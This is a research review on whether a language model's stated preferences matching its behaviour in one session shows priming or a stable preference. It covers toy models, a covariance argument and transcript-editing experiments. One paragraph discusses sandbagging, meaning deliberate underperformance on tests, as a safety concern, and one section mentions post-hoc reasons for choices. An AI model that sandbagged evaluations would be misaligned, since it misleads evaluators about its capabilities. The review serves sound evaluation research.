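# Priming or stable preference: what it shows when a language model's stated preferences match its behaviour in the same session

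## What is the worry about measuring preferences and behaviour in one session?

Researchers have begun to study large language models somewhat as psychologists study people. They ask a model what it prefers or values, observe what it does in a task, and check whether the two agree. Many take agreement as a sign that the model has a lasting preference that guides both what it says and what it does. But much of this research takes both measurements in a single conversation. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, so it makes its later choice from a text that already contains its earlier answer, and that answer may be what makes the two match.

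### How a chat model produces a reply

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Many different architectures are called "LLMs", and *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) identifies next-token prediction as their shared purpose.

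In a chat, the software combines the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one long text, which the model continues. Each new reply depends on everything in that text, including anything the model has already said about itself. It also depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training that stay the same across conversations.

Nothing else carries over by default. Researchers mostly reach commercial models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI's documentation describes each text generation request to its models as "independent and stateless". According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers likewise send the full conversation history with each request. A model in a chat seems to remember earlier turns because the user's software resends the transcript every time. An experimenter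 can also write the model's side of that transcript, since Anthropic accepts earlier replies that did not come from the model. Both companies offer features that store a conversation on their servers, but these only save the developer from resending it, and OpenAI still bills the earlier text as input. A new request that includes no transcript and uses none of these features gives the model no trace of any earlier question.

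A session is one conversation with a model, in which the model produces each reply from all the text so far. Separate queries are independent calls, none of which contains text from the others. A stated preference is what a model says it prefers, values or intends when someone asks it to, for example, choose between two things, rank a list or rate its agreement on a scale. Behaviour is what the model does in a task, such as the advice it gives, whether it refuses, or how many questions it answers correctly. The line between the two is not perfectly sharp, because both are text the model writes on request, but in a behavioural task nobody asks the model about itself.

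A latent preference is a lasting tendency, fixed by training, that would show in both a model's statements and its behaviour without either causing the other. The definition requires only that the same tendency reappear when the earlier conversation is gone, so a model could have a latent preference without feelings or deliberation.

### The objection

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute write in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) that most earlier studies of whether models' preferences predict their behaviour measure both in the same session. The correlations therefore "may reflect priming rather than consistent latent preferences". Priming, a term from psychology, here means that earlier text in a session changes a later response although nobody instructed the model to change.

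That sentence raises a possibility, and Slama and colleagues do not run a same-session version of their experiment to test it. They design around it instead. They first asked five models to choose between 72 entities, such as a user might donate to, in all 2,556 possible pairs. They then gave the models donation decisions and other tasks in queries that contained nothing of the preference questions. (Donation advice still followed the stated preferences closely; performance on other tasks mostly did not.)

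In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) list three things that could produce agreement within a session: a real disposition, priming by the context, and surface self-consistency, where the model avoids contradicting what is already in the conversation. They use "common-cause coupling" for cases where a stable state of the model shapes both the self-report and the behaviour, and "within-session context priming" for agreement that depends on the self-report still being in the text when the model acts. Researchers can distinguish the two by removing the self-report from the context and measuring the behaviour again. When Kocielnik and colleagues did this, the results differed from task to task.

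The worry matters for safety evaluation because of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test so that evaluators underestimate what a model can do. Earlier experiments had shown that models can sandbag when told to. Slama and colleagues argue that this leaves open whether a model would do so unprompted, which would require its preferences to influence its behaviour without an instruction to let them. They therefore treat preference-driven behaviour as a possible precondition for sandbagging and other strategic misbehaviour. Researchers who measure preferences and behaviour in one session could conclude that a model meets this precondition even if its preferences have no influence once the preference question is removed. If the influence is real, test scores partly measure what a model likes, and users get better or worse help for reasons they cannot see.

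The worry also matters in practice, because developers would like to predict a model's behaviour from questionnaires, which are easier to run than behavioural tests. But Kocielnik and colleagues point out that in ordinary use, a model's statements about itself and its later behaviour rarely occur in the same conversation. A correlation that exists only when they do is of little use for that prediction.

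Research on AI welfare relies on the same kind of agreement, perhaps more heavily. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what three Claude models said they would like to talk about with what the models chose to read in a virtual environment of four rooms. They assume that satisfying a subject's preferences goes along with its welfare, and they count a preference as stable when statements and choices correlate significantly. They reason that any single measure of a model's welfare is easy to dismiss, but that if several independent measures agree, the best explanation is that they measure the same thing.

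The argument requires the two measurements to be independent. If the first influences the second, they will tend to agree whether or not they reflect a welfare-relevant state. Tagliabue and Dung partly meet this condition. They collected the stated interests beforehand in separate API calls, 100 per model for each of three prompts, so these statements could not prime the choices directly. But inside the virtual environment, the software gave the model its own descriptions of the rooms and its action history at every step, so the first choices in a run could still influence later ones.

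### Two models that agree with themselves

Two hypothetical models show why one session cannot distinguish priming from a stable preference. Model P has no preferences. It chooses between two options at random, with equal probability, unless it can see its earlier answer to the same choice, in which case it repeats that answer 90% of the time. Model L has a fixed ranking of all the options and picks the higher-ranked one 95% of the time. Each of its choices is independent of the others, even when it can see an earlier answer.

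A researcher asks each model which of two charities it prefers and then, in the same session, which of the two a user should support. P's second answer matches its first 90% of the time. L's answers match when it follows its ranking twice or departs from it twice, which happens with probability

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905.

So P's answers agree with each other 90% of the time, and L's 90.5%. The researcher would need tens of thousands of question pairs per model to tell these rates apart with any confidence. Even that would not help in general, because a version of L that followed its ranking about 94.7% of the time would match P's rate exactly.

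Now the researcher puts the two questions in separate queries. Each of P's answers is a new coin toss, so its two answers match 50% of the time, while L's still match 90.5% of the time. Twenty pairs will usually be enough to tell P from L, because P's answers should match on about ten of them and L's on about eighteen.

Real models' choices can look much like L's. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports fitting a single ranking to each of seven models' pairwise choices in each of four domains (religions, animals, countries and policies). The rankings predicted choices left out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of 94.4%, and never less than 88.9%. A fixed ranking with occasional lapses would give about the same result, but this result only compares choices with other choices, not with behaviour in a task.

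A real model could also be a mixture, acting like L on some pairs and like P on others. If the split is half and half, it will again agree with itself about 90% of the time in one session and about 70% in separate queries. The same-session figure is compatible with any proportion of the two.

### Shifting an average and creating a correlation

Priming can change both a model's average behaviour and its coherence, the correlation between what it states and what it does. A change in average behaviour is a level shift. For example, Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy, such as a loss-averse way of playing a card game, tended to adopt it without being told to.

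A simple equation keeps them apart. For each item in a study, let S be how strongly the model says it prefers the item, T its latent preference for the item, and B how favourably it treats the item in the task:

B = c + aT + kS + noise.

Here c is a constant that applies to all items alike, a is the influence of the latent preference on behaviour, and k is the pull of the earlier statement. If the noise is unrelated to S, the covariance of statement and behaviour (the quantity from which one computes the correlation) is

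Cov(S, B) = a·Cov(S, T) + k·Var(S).

The constant c has dropped out, so a questionnaire that makes the model more generous to every charity by the same amount changes the average but not the correlation. The second term is positive whenever k is positive and the statements vary, even if a is zero and no latent preference affects behaviour. Model L is roughly the case where a is positive and k is zero, and model P is roughly the case where a is zero and k is positive. In separate queries, k is zero because the task prompt does not contain the model's statement.

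An obvious check for priming is to run the behavioural task with and without a preceding questionnaire and compare the averages. This check detects a change in c but can miss k completely. It would find no priming in Model P, which chooses each option half the time with or without the questionnaire, because its questionnaire answer is also equally likely to favour either option. Yet if the researcher scores one option as 1 and the other as 0, P's two answers in the same session correlate at 0.8.

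Level shifts can still produce a correlation when a study pools conversations that push in different directions. Suppose half the conversations open with a passage that favours caution and half with one that favours risk, and each passage shifts both the model's self-report and its play. In the pooled data, cautious statements will go with cautious play, even if the two are unrelated within each half. Kocielnik and colleagues describe a confound of this sort, in which an evaluative prompt acts as a weak instruction and shifts both measurements in the direction it suggests. A large enough shift can also hide a correlation. If an opening question leads the model to recommend the maximum donation for every charity, the recommendations no longer vary, so they can't correlate with anything.

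### What the correlation runs over

To correlate attitudes with behaviour, psychologists usually give several hundred people a questionnaire and a task, then check whether those who score higher on one also score higher on the other. A single language model does not provide such a group. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ask whether a model is one individual whose answers vary a little or a population from which each query draws a new individual, and note that the literature treats it both ways. Factor analysis, the standard method for finding the dimensions behind a set of test answers, needs a sample of respondents from a population, and *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* observes that even defining that population is difficult for language models.

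Researchers also have little variation to work with. Sühr and colleagues had models repeatedly fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire without assigning them a character, and the answers varied too little for factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. To get variation, they used persona prompting, which tells the model to answer as a described character. In another version, they fixed the answer to the first item and had the model answer the other 59 in the same context window. Any variation this second method adds comes from one answer influencing the rest, which is what worries Slama and colleagues.

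A correlation for language models therefore has to run over something other than persons. In practice that has meant items, models or prompt conditions.

Slama and colleagues use items. They take one model at a time, each of their 72 entities is a data point, and they ask whether the model treats the entities it ranks higher more favourably. This comes closest to the ordinary idea of acting on a preference. It does not establish that the preference is peculiar to the model. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, collected about 75 million ratings of more than 100,000 words from ten models and split each rating into parts:

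rating = overall mean + word + model + (model × word) + noise.

The word term is the part of a rating that all the models share. The model term is a general bias, such as a tendency to give high numbers, and it drops out of a correlation over items just as c did above. The interaction term is the part specific to that model and that word. On average, the word term accounted for 32.1% of the variance and the interaction term for 16.9%. For valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a word is, the interaction term accounted for only 4.8%, its lowest share on any of the 14 scales. Rating words is quite different from choosing between charities, but the result suggests that a strong correlation over items may largely reflect a consensus that most models have learned, and that another model's ranking might predict the behaviour nearly as well. Such a tendency would still count as a latent preference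 by the definition above, since training fixed it, but it would not be distinctive to that model.

Other studies measure correlations across models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compares each model's mean score on a psychological test with its mean behaviour in a related task, and finds negative or only weakly positive correlations for sexism, racism and one moral scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but filled its recommendation letters for women with words about warmth and generosity. Such correlations can help someone choose between models, but they cannot show whether any one model acts on its own preferences. Each model could follow its own ranking even if the averages correlate negatively across models. Slama and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a study by Chiu and colleagues (2025) links values to risky behaviour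 between models, not within one. These correlations also rest on few models, and models from the same family are hardly independent data points.

The remaining choice is to vary the conditions under which one model answers. Kocielnik and colleagues ran each model about 54 times per task with different temperatures, random seeds and system prompts (the developer's standing instructions), and tested whether its behaviour changed when its self-report did. This is a different question from whether the model has a preference, as model L shows. If L is asked about the same two charities under 54 conditions, its statements and its advice will each follow its ranking about 95% of the time. The lapses in one are independent of the lapses in the other, so the expected correlation is zero. Over many different pairs of charities, with each option ranked higher about half the time, L's two answers would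 correlate at 0.81. Model P, which has no preference, would reach 0.8 under either design so long as both questions came in one session.

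## How can an earlier answer change a later choice?

Model P repeated its earlier answer 90% of the time, but the example doesn't show why a language model would do that. There are at least four possible explanations. The model may copy or continue a pattern in the text. It may stay consistent with a position it has already taken. The question may raise a topic that the model would otherwise have given little weight. Or the model may read the question as a hint about what the person asking wants.

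Copying and consistency depend on the model's earlier answer, whereas a salient topic or a hint comes from the question and would influence the later choice even if the answer were deleted from the transcript. Researchers can therefore tell some of these routes apart by editing the transcript and having the model continue from there.

### What each route predicts

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it prefers an animal charity or a literacy charity, and the model names the animal charity. The researcher then asks which of the two a user should support.

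A model can copy an earlier answer through text prediction alone. If "the animal charity" has just followed a choice between these two options, a model that continues patterns is more likely to repeat the phrase when the choice comes up again. Most demonstrations from 2024 were this simple. In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) told models that a friend had guessed there were 750 jellybeans in a jar, then asked for their own estimate. The models tended to choose 800 from the options 50, 200, 800 and 1,200. The researchers attribute this to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt. But the number came from somebody else, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a model's own earlier answers.

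Consistency requires the model to treat the earlier answer as its own, though this need not involve anything like pride or embarrassment. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) draws on an account in which text in the context is evidence about what the model is dealing with, and it treats the model's own earlier answer as such evidence.

A small calculation shows how this could produce Model P. Suppose a model has no preference, but writes its side of each conversation as the words of a single speaker. Before the first question, the speaker is equally likely to be an animal lover or a book lover, and either would name their favourite charity 95% of the time. One answer in favour of animals raises the probability of an animal lover from 50% to 95%. The model will then name the animal charity again with probability

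0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905.

That is exactly how often Model L agrees with itself, though L has a fixed ranking and this model doesn't. In a new session, this model starts again from 50%. The effect also grows with repetition. After two answers in favour of animals, the probability of a third is about 0.948, so a long questionnaire should make the model more likely to repeat its answer than a single question would.

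A question can also affect a later choice through salience. One that mentions animals may lead the model to give animal suffering more weight in its advice, whichever charity it named. A question can also hint at the answer the user wants, but only if it is slanted. Someone who asks whether the model intends to play a card game cautiously may seem to want caution, and the model may then say it will be cautious and play that way. Kocielnik and colleagues use "self-report compliance" for the questionnaire part of this effect, in which a model endorses whatever policy the questions describe.

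The routes predict different results when a researcher edits the conversation:

| Edit to the earlier exchange | Copying | Consistency | Salience | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the answer, keep the question | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | Effect remains | Effect remains |
| Replace the answer with a neutral one | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | Effect remains | Effect remains |
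| Reverse the answer | Choice reverses | Choice reverses | No change | No change |
| Credit the answer to someone else | No change | Effect weakens or disappears | No change | No change |
| Reverse the slant of the question, keep the answer | No change | No change | Little change | Choice reverses |
| Delete both question and answer | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | Effect disappears |

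To separate copying from consistency, a researcher has to change who gave the answer, or follow it with a task in which there is nothing to copy. Deleting or reversing the answer isn't enough, because copying and consistency predict the same result. If agreement falls when the two measurements move into separate queries (the last row), something in the shared session had raised it, but this doesn't show whether it was the question or the answer.

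The distinction also matters for coherence. In the equation from the previous section, copying and consistency contribute to k, the influence of the earlier statement, so they create a correlation between statement and choice. Salience and hints mostly change the constant, c, if the same kind of question precedes every item. Salience could also raise a, the influence of the latent preference. For example, a model with a real but weak preference for animal charities might act on it only after a question mentions them. A same-session study would then detect a real preference but overstate how much it guides ordinary behaviour.

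### Question effects in people

Long before language models existed, Schuman and Presser (1981) documented how earlier survey questions influence the answers to later ones. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) describes a poll that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Changing the order of the two questions changed the share who agreed by up to eight percentage points. But respondents were almost equally likely to give different answers about the two men in either order, with probabilities of 0.221 and 0.225.

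The QQ equality is the prediction that this rate will be the same in both orders. *Auditing Question-Order Effects* proposes it as a test for language models that can see their earlier answers, but it doesn't test for priming by an answer. Model P would pass, since its two answers disagree 10% of the time whichever question comes first.

Feldman and Lynch (1988) argued that a survey can create the attitude it sets out to measure. A respondent without a ready opinion forms one when asked, and can then use that answer as a basis for the next. They called the result "self-generated validity", because the measurement produces some of the correlation that seems to validate it. Asking can also change behaviour outside the survey. Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993) found that people were more likely to buy a car or a personal computer if researchers had asked them whether they intended to.

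Human precedents make priming in language models plausible, but they don't establish how it works there, and some of the human evidence is weak. Shaikh and colleagues illustrate priming with an experiment in which people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age, a result that later researchers failed to reproduce. It is also hard to get a second, fully independent measurement from a person, who will generally remember having answered the first time. A researcher can avoid that problem with a language model by removing the earlier answer from its context.

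### Hiding a model's answer from it

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two possible answers. A second prompt then asked for a final answer. In some conditions the model could see its first answer, and in others the researchers had replaced it with "xx". The second prompt could also contain made-up advice, presented as coming from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers tested every question in all 36 combinations of these conditions.

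On average, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. The conditions without advice give the cleanest comparison, because the model had received no new information. In those conditions, it never switched when its first answer was visible, but it sometimes switched when the answer was hidden, because the researchers sampled its answers at temperature 1 and the second prompt differed slightly from the first. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the model switched 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible.

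The researchers also measured the probability that the model assigned to its first choice. Seeing that choice raised that probability by 0.21. The increase was unjustified, because the model's own guess gave it no new information about the city. When the answer was hidden and the model received no advice, its confidence almost exactly matched that of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two older OpenAI models, were also more likely to keep an answer when they could see it.

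To find the cause, Kumaran and colleagues first tested for simple copying. They asked which of two numbers was even, a task on which the model made no errors, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, against 8.8% when the researchers displayed its real answer, so it was evidently still processing the question. This rules out only the crudest kind of copying, because the model could check the planted answer against the correct one. A choice between two charities offers no such check, so the test is least informative about questions on which a model has no firm view.

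Another experiment tested whether text in the prompt simply outweighs knowledge stored in the model's parameters. The researchers invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so all the relevant information was in the text. The model still changed its answer less often when its earlier answer was visible (17.2% of the time) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

In the most informative variation, the only change was that the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model of similar size. Seeing the answer then made no significant difference. The model departed from it 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This result fits consistency with the model's own earlier answers better than copying, because copying a visible letter should not depend on who chose it.

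This result should be applied to preferences with caution, for two reasons. The questions were factual and had right answers. The second prompt also included a statement that the model could see its original answer above and could change it. That wording draws more attention to the first answer than an ordinary questionnaire followed by a task would, and it may have made the effect larger.

How researchers alter an answer also matters. Kumaran and colleagues edited the transcript. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a user instead tells each of 15 models that it preferred the opposite of the response it had chosen, while its real choice stays in the conversation. A model that goes along with this may be deferring to the user rather than following its own earlier answer.

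### From an arbitrary choice to a preference

An earlier answer can apparently create a preference where none existed. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. The models had made no secret choice at that point, because every run had the same transcript and nothing in the model could have distinguished a run where it had "chosen" option 3 from one where it had "chosen" option 8. When asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten.

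Once the context contained a particular choice, though, the model assigned that option about 99.9% of its answer probability. After the model had made a choice itself, its later stated preference matched that choice in about 99% of branches, which are different continuations from the same starting point. This is close to Model P, with 99% in place of 90%. A researcher who saw only one branch could easily conclude that the model had liked the option all along. The study also concludes that a model can give a reason for its choice afterwards even if that reason had no part in causing it.

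A model's own answer to one question can also steer its answers to other questions, even when neither the user nor the system prompt asks it to be consistent. *Written Once, Read Differently* calls this self-commitment. In each of 22 models, the researchers found a single direction, which is a fixed pattern across the numbers that make up the model's internal state. When they subtracted that pattern as the model ran, self-commitment disappeared in all 22.

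That is strong evidence that the effect is real and widespread, because the researchers intervened on the models rather than just observing a correlation. It is still unclear what the direction represents. Removing it might stop the model from treating an answer as its own, or from using earlier answers at all. Also, the model plays a survey respondent in the study's main setting, and a model that imitates people filling in surveys may imitate their consistency too.

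*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) takes longer conversations in which a model's performance had deteriorated, changes some of the model's earlier replies, and lets the conversations continue. The outcomes changed even when the researchers controlled for the length of the history. Most of the selected conversations were sensitive to such changes, but only at some positions. If preferences work the same way, one questionnaire answer might strongly affect the later task while the next has almost no effect, so a researcher who deleted a single answer and saw no change could not rule out priming.

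### When the earlier text is an essay

An essay gives the model much more text to continue than a one-word answer does, because it contains arguments and a tone as well as a choice. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from research on cognitive dissonance, the theory that people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their attitudes and change their attitudes to reduce it. In the human studies, people write an essay against their own view and often move towards the position they defended, particularly if they believe they chose to write the essay.

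In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on an unrelated topic, the normal distribution. After each essay, it rated Putin on four questions. The prompt instructed it to base its answers on its broad knowledge of Putin and the world, not on the previous task. It rated him about one standard deviation above the overall average after a favourable essay and about one below it after a hostile essay. The difference between the two groups was 3.8 times the typical spread within a group, far larger than in comparable experiments with people.

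Lehr and colleagues recognised that this might be a "context window effect", in which positive text simply leads to more positive text. They expected such an effect not to depend on whether the model had chosen its essay. Their second study therefore had 900 runs, in which they either ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay or told it that it could choose freely, while adding that one kind would be more useful to them. Choice made the shift larger:

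| Average rating of Putin (in standard deviations) | Ordered to write | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| After a favourable essay | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| After an unrelated essay | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| After a hostile essay | −0.913 | −1.081 |

The gap between favourable and hostile essays was 1.76 when GPT-4o had no choice and 2.32 when it did, so about three quarters of the larger gap appeared without choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that context effects may account for that part, and they interpret the rest as a sign that GPT-4o has an analogue of a human self. To check whether the model had simply written better essays when it could choose, they had Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model, rate the essays for quality and positivity. Controlling for these ratings barely changed the effect.

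Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reject this reading. They point out that everything a model does in a conversation depends on its context window, so a "context window effect" isn't a rival explanation that could be ruled out. They also repeated the first study three times with a new condition in which the user's message supplied the essay. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay whether the model wrote it or the user supplied it, both in the chat interface and through the API. This happened even when the researchers put the whole exchange into one message.

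In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that they had described the model as mimicking human dissonance, not as sentient. They also say that their new data invalidate the critics' evidence.

The critique shows that a text can change a model's stated attitude even if the model didn't write it. Authorship may still matter, because the shift could occur in both cases but be larger in one. The critique also doesn't explain the effect of choice, since Cummins and colleagues repeated only the study in which every run offered a choice. However, the evidence for that effect comes from comparing two wordings of a prompt, and small differences in wording can change models' output considerably. A better test would use several ways of offering and withholding a choice.

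Essays and single-letter answers may influence a model in different ways. This would explain why the essay experiments seem to conflict with those of Kumaran and colleagues, where an answer lost its influence once the prompt credited it to another model. A letter such as "b" conveys only that somebody chose it, so it matters who did. An essay full of praise for Putin can make further praise more probable regardless of its author. When the essay is in the user's message, the model may also treat it as evidence of the user's opinions. If this is right, a bare choice between two charities would prime a model mainly by giving it an earlier choice to stay consistent with, while an answer with several sentences of reasons could also prime it through its content.

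A stricter test of whether attribution matters would keep the text the same and change only whether it is attributed to the model. *Who Flips?* (2026) does this with arguments against a model's factual answers. One version of the prompt adds a note that the model produced the reasoning in an earlier session, and another omits the note. The same comparison would work for a statement of preference.

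### How far one stated value spreads

In most studies of preferences and behaviour, the later task doesn't repeat the earlier question, so priming can explain the agreement only if a statement about one thing influences behaviour in another. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can make that kind of connection when told to take on a value.

The researchers gave six models a 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 human values. The psychological theory behind it arranges the values in a circle, where neighbours such as independence and stimulation are compatible and opposites such as independence and conformity conflict. One version of the prompt, called the Value Anchor, told the model to answer as a person with a particular value, such as someone who obeys all rules and laws. The models gave that value and its neighbours similarly high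 scores, and gave the values on the opposite side of the circle the lowest scores. Only Gemma 2 9B departed noticeably from this pattern.

The prompt didn't mention the other 18 values, so the model must have based its answers about them on what it had learned about how human values relate to each other. Rozen and colleagues also compared the resulting pattern of correlations with human data, using a distance measure on which zero is a perfect match. At temperature 0, the anchor reduced the distance from 0.87 to 0.11 for Gemini Pro and from 0.92 to 0.23 for GPT-4.

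The experiment shows that models can derive a whole profile from a single value when the anchor explicitly instructs them to play a character. Such an instruction falls outside priming as defined here, so the experiment doesn't show that a model that merely said in an earlier answer that it values the environment will go on to act like an environmentalist.

The basic version of the questionnaire even gives some reason to doubt it. Each model answered all 57 items in the same context window, with no anchor. If each answer strongly committed the model to a character, a coherent profile should have emerged. Instead, the answers either hardly varied between runs or were inconsistent, with different scores for questions about the same value. These are old models, though, and they had to reply with bare numbers, which may be a weaker commitment than a stated choice.

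### The influence of the question itself

The remaining routes start from the question, and the evidence for them is less direct. Kocielnik and colleagues come closest to testing for hints. Their models tended to adopt a policy after evaluating it, and the policies came in opposite pairs, such as loss-averse and gain-seeking play in the card game. Salience alone can't easily explain this, since both policies in a pair raise the same topic but call for opposite choices.

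A hint in the question explains the result better, but the model's answers also remained in the conversation and may have played a part. The model may have endorsed each policy because the question seemed to favour it, then acted to stay consistent with that endorsement. In that case, the hint would have affected its behaviour through its answer. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to keep the questions and remove only the answers.

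*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) uses this kind of edit to study the quality of replies. It compares a model's replies when it sees the full conversation with its replies when it sees only the user's earlier messages, and also tests versions with short summaries of the model's turns or with no history. In one example, the model writes correct code for t-SNE, a method of plotting complex data, only when its previous reply is removed from the context. The same comparison could also be used in preference research. If a model's advice still shifts when its answers to a questionnaire are removed and only the items remain, the shift comes from salience or a hint. If the shift disappears, it came from the model's answers.

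Several routes could explain the results of experiments on question order. *CAPE* (2025), which tests models' personalities in context, presents the same personality questions in random order, grouped by trait, or rotating from one trait to the next. The order hardly affected GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, but it considerably changed the profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B, especially when questions were grouped by trait. Grouping puts similar questions next to each other, which should strengthen copying and consistency. It also keeps the model on one topic for longer, so an effect of salience would look much the same.

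In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), language models including GPT-5 also gave business models significantly different ratings on many criteria when the researchers collected the ratings jointly rather than separately. This comparison shows that the shared context had an effect, but not what in that context produced it.

*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) compares answers to the same question in different conversations. Llama 3.1 sometimes gave a different kind of answer depending on what had come before, and did so more often in conversations that stayed on one topic. Salience could explain this, since such conversations keep one subject prominent. So could consistency, since they also contain more earlier answers that bear on the question.

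### Which routes have experimental support

The best-supported explanation is that the model favours choices consistent with its own earlier answer. Researchers have hidden that answer, replaced it, changed who it was attributed to and removed the corresponding direction inside the model, and each time the effect changed roughly as this explanation predicts. The essay experiments also directly support the explanation that the model continues the content or tone of earlier text, whoever wrote it. Exact copying probably contributes when the later question repeats the earlier options, but Kumaran and colleagues' experiments suggest it isn't the main cause.

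The studies in which models adopted a policy after evaluating it partly support the idea that hints can change a later choice. Topic salience might also change a model's choices on its own, or strengthen the influence of a preference the model already has, but both ideas remain conjecture.

None of these experiments reverses a model's stated preference in the transcript and then measures its behaviour in a different kind of task, such as how many questions it answers correctly for a cause it has just claimed to favour. An earlier answer can clearly change a later answer to the same or a related question, but how much it changes the effort or care a model puts into a task is still unknown.

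## Which studies are open to the objection?

Whether the objection applies to a study depends on what text its two measurements shared. This can differ between results in the same paper, because researchers sometimes run two tasks separately to see how a model does on each, then put both in one prompt to calculate a correlation.

### Word associations and decisions in one prompt

Slama and colleagues cite a 2025 *PNAS* study of stereotypes. In its preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for biases in models that pass the usual bias tests. They adapt the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. A chat model has no comparable reaction time, so they score the pairings instead.

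In one version, the prompt gives the model two names, Julia and Ben, and 14 words in random order. Seven are about home and family, and seven are about work. The model writes one of the names after each word, and the researchers calculate

bias = N(Julia, home) / N(Julia) + N(Ben, work) / N(Ben) − 1.

N(Julia, home) is the number of home words the model gave to Julia, and N(Julia) is the total number of words it gave her. The score runs from −1 to 1. If Julia gets all the home words and Ben all the work words, it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If Julia gets three home words and one work word, and Ben gets the rest, it is 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. (The preprint gives 0.29 for a similar example, because it divides by the seven words of each kind and not by the number each name received.)

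Nobody asks the model what it prefers, so its answers are not strictly stated preferences, but they could still influence a later decision in the same way.

In the decision task, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, then recommends one of them to lead a workshop on, say, weddings and the other to lead one on management. A stereotyped recommendation scores 1 and the reverse scores 0, so an unbiased model would average 0.5. Bai and colleagues had the model write new profiles each time so that the results wouldn't depend on one wording, but this means the model bases its decision on details it has just made up. In one published reply, it recommends Julia for a workshop on "home" because of an interest in home management that it had invented for her. The bias may enter when the model writes the profile, and the decision may just follow from that. The procedure still produces stereotyped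 recommendations, but it doesn't show what the model would do with two real CVs.

Bai and colleagues ran both tests on eight models and 21 stereotypes, and found bias on 19 of the 21 in each test. GPT-4 had an average association score of 0.39 in the main replication, and it made the stereotyped choice 60% of the time in one version of the decision test. They ran the two tests separately for these averages, so the association test cannot have primed the decisions.

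The correlation between the two tasks is open to the objection. Bai and colleagues reason that implicit bias in people predicts behaviour at the level of the individual. To get something like individuals from GPT-4, they had it complete both tasks in a single prompt, one after the other, and treated each run as one individual. The model's word associations were therefore in its context when it wrote the profiles and made its decision.

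Across 617 runs, a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68 (95% confidence interval about 2.1 to 3.4). In the fitted model, the probability of such a decision was about 61% at a score of 0 and 81% at a score of 1.

The choice of unit makes this result especially hard to interpret. GPT-4's parameters are the same in every run, so any latent association between women and the home is also the same. In the equation for statement and behaviour, T is therefore constant across runs that use the same stereotype and names, and the term a·Cov(S, T) is zero. Among those runs, a correlation can come only from the influence of the earlier answers, k, or from incidental features of the prompt that affect both tasks. T varies across stereotypes, so a latent association could make the two scores rise and fall together there. But the regression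 pools all the runs, so it can't separate correlation within a stereotype from correlation across stereotypes.

The preprint's tables give GPT-4's average on each task for every stereotype when the tasks were run separately, which allows a rough check. Across all 21 stereotypes, the correlation between its association scores in the main replication and its decisions in one later version is 0.03. However, four of the stereotypes are poor matches, because the association test pairs ethnic names with pleasant and unpleasant words while the decisions concern jobs. Without those four, the correlation is 0.32, which can't be distinguished from zero with 17 data points. The word lists also differ somewhat between the two tables. The separate runs therefore neither confirm nor rule out the link.

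Some of the wording in the published replies looks like carry-over from the association test. When asked to assign roles in a team, a model recommends Jason as the head because of his confidence and dominance, and Sandra as the supporter because of her "submissive and obedient qualities". The association test for this stereotype includes the words "confident", "dominant", "submissive" and "obey", but the decision prompt contains none of them. But the preprint doesn't identify which replies came from combined prompts, and a model could have produced these stereotypes without seeing the test's word list.

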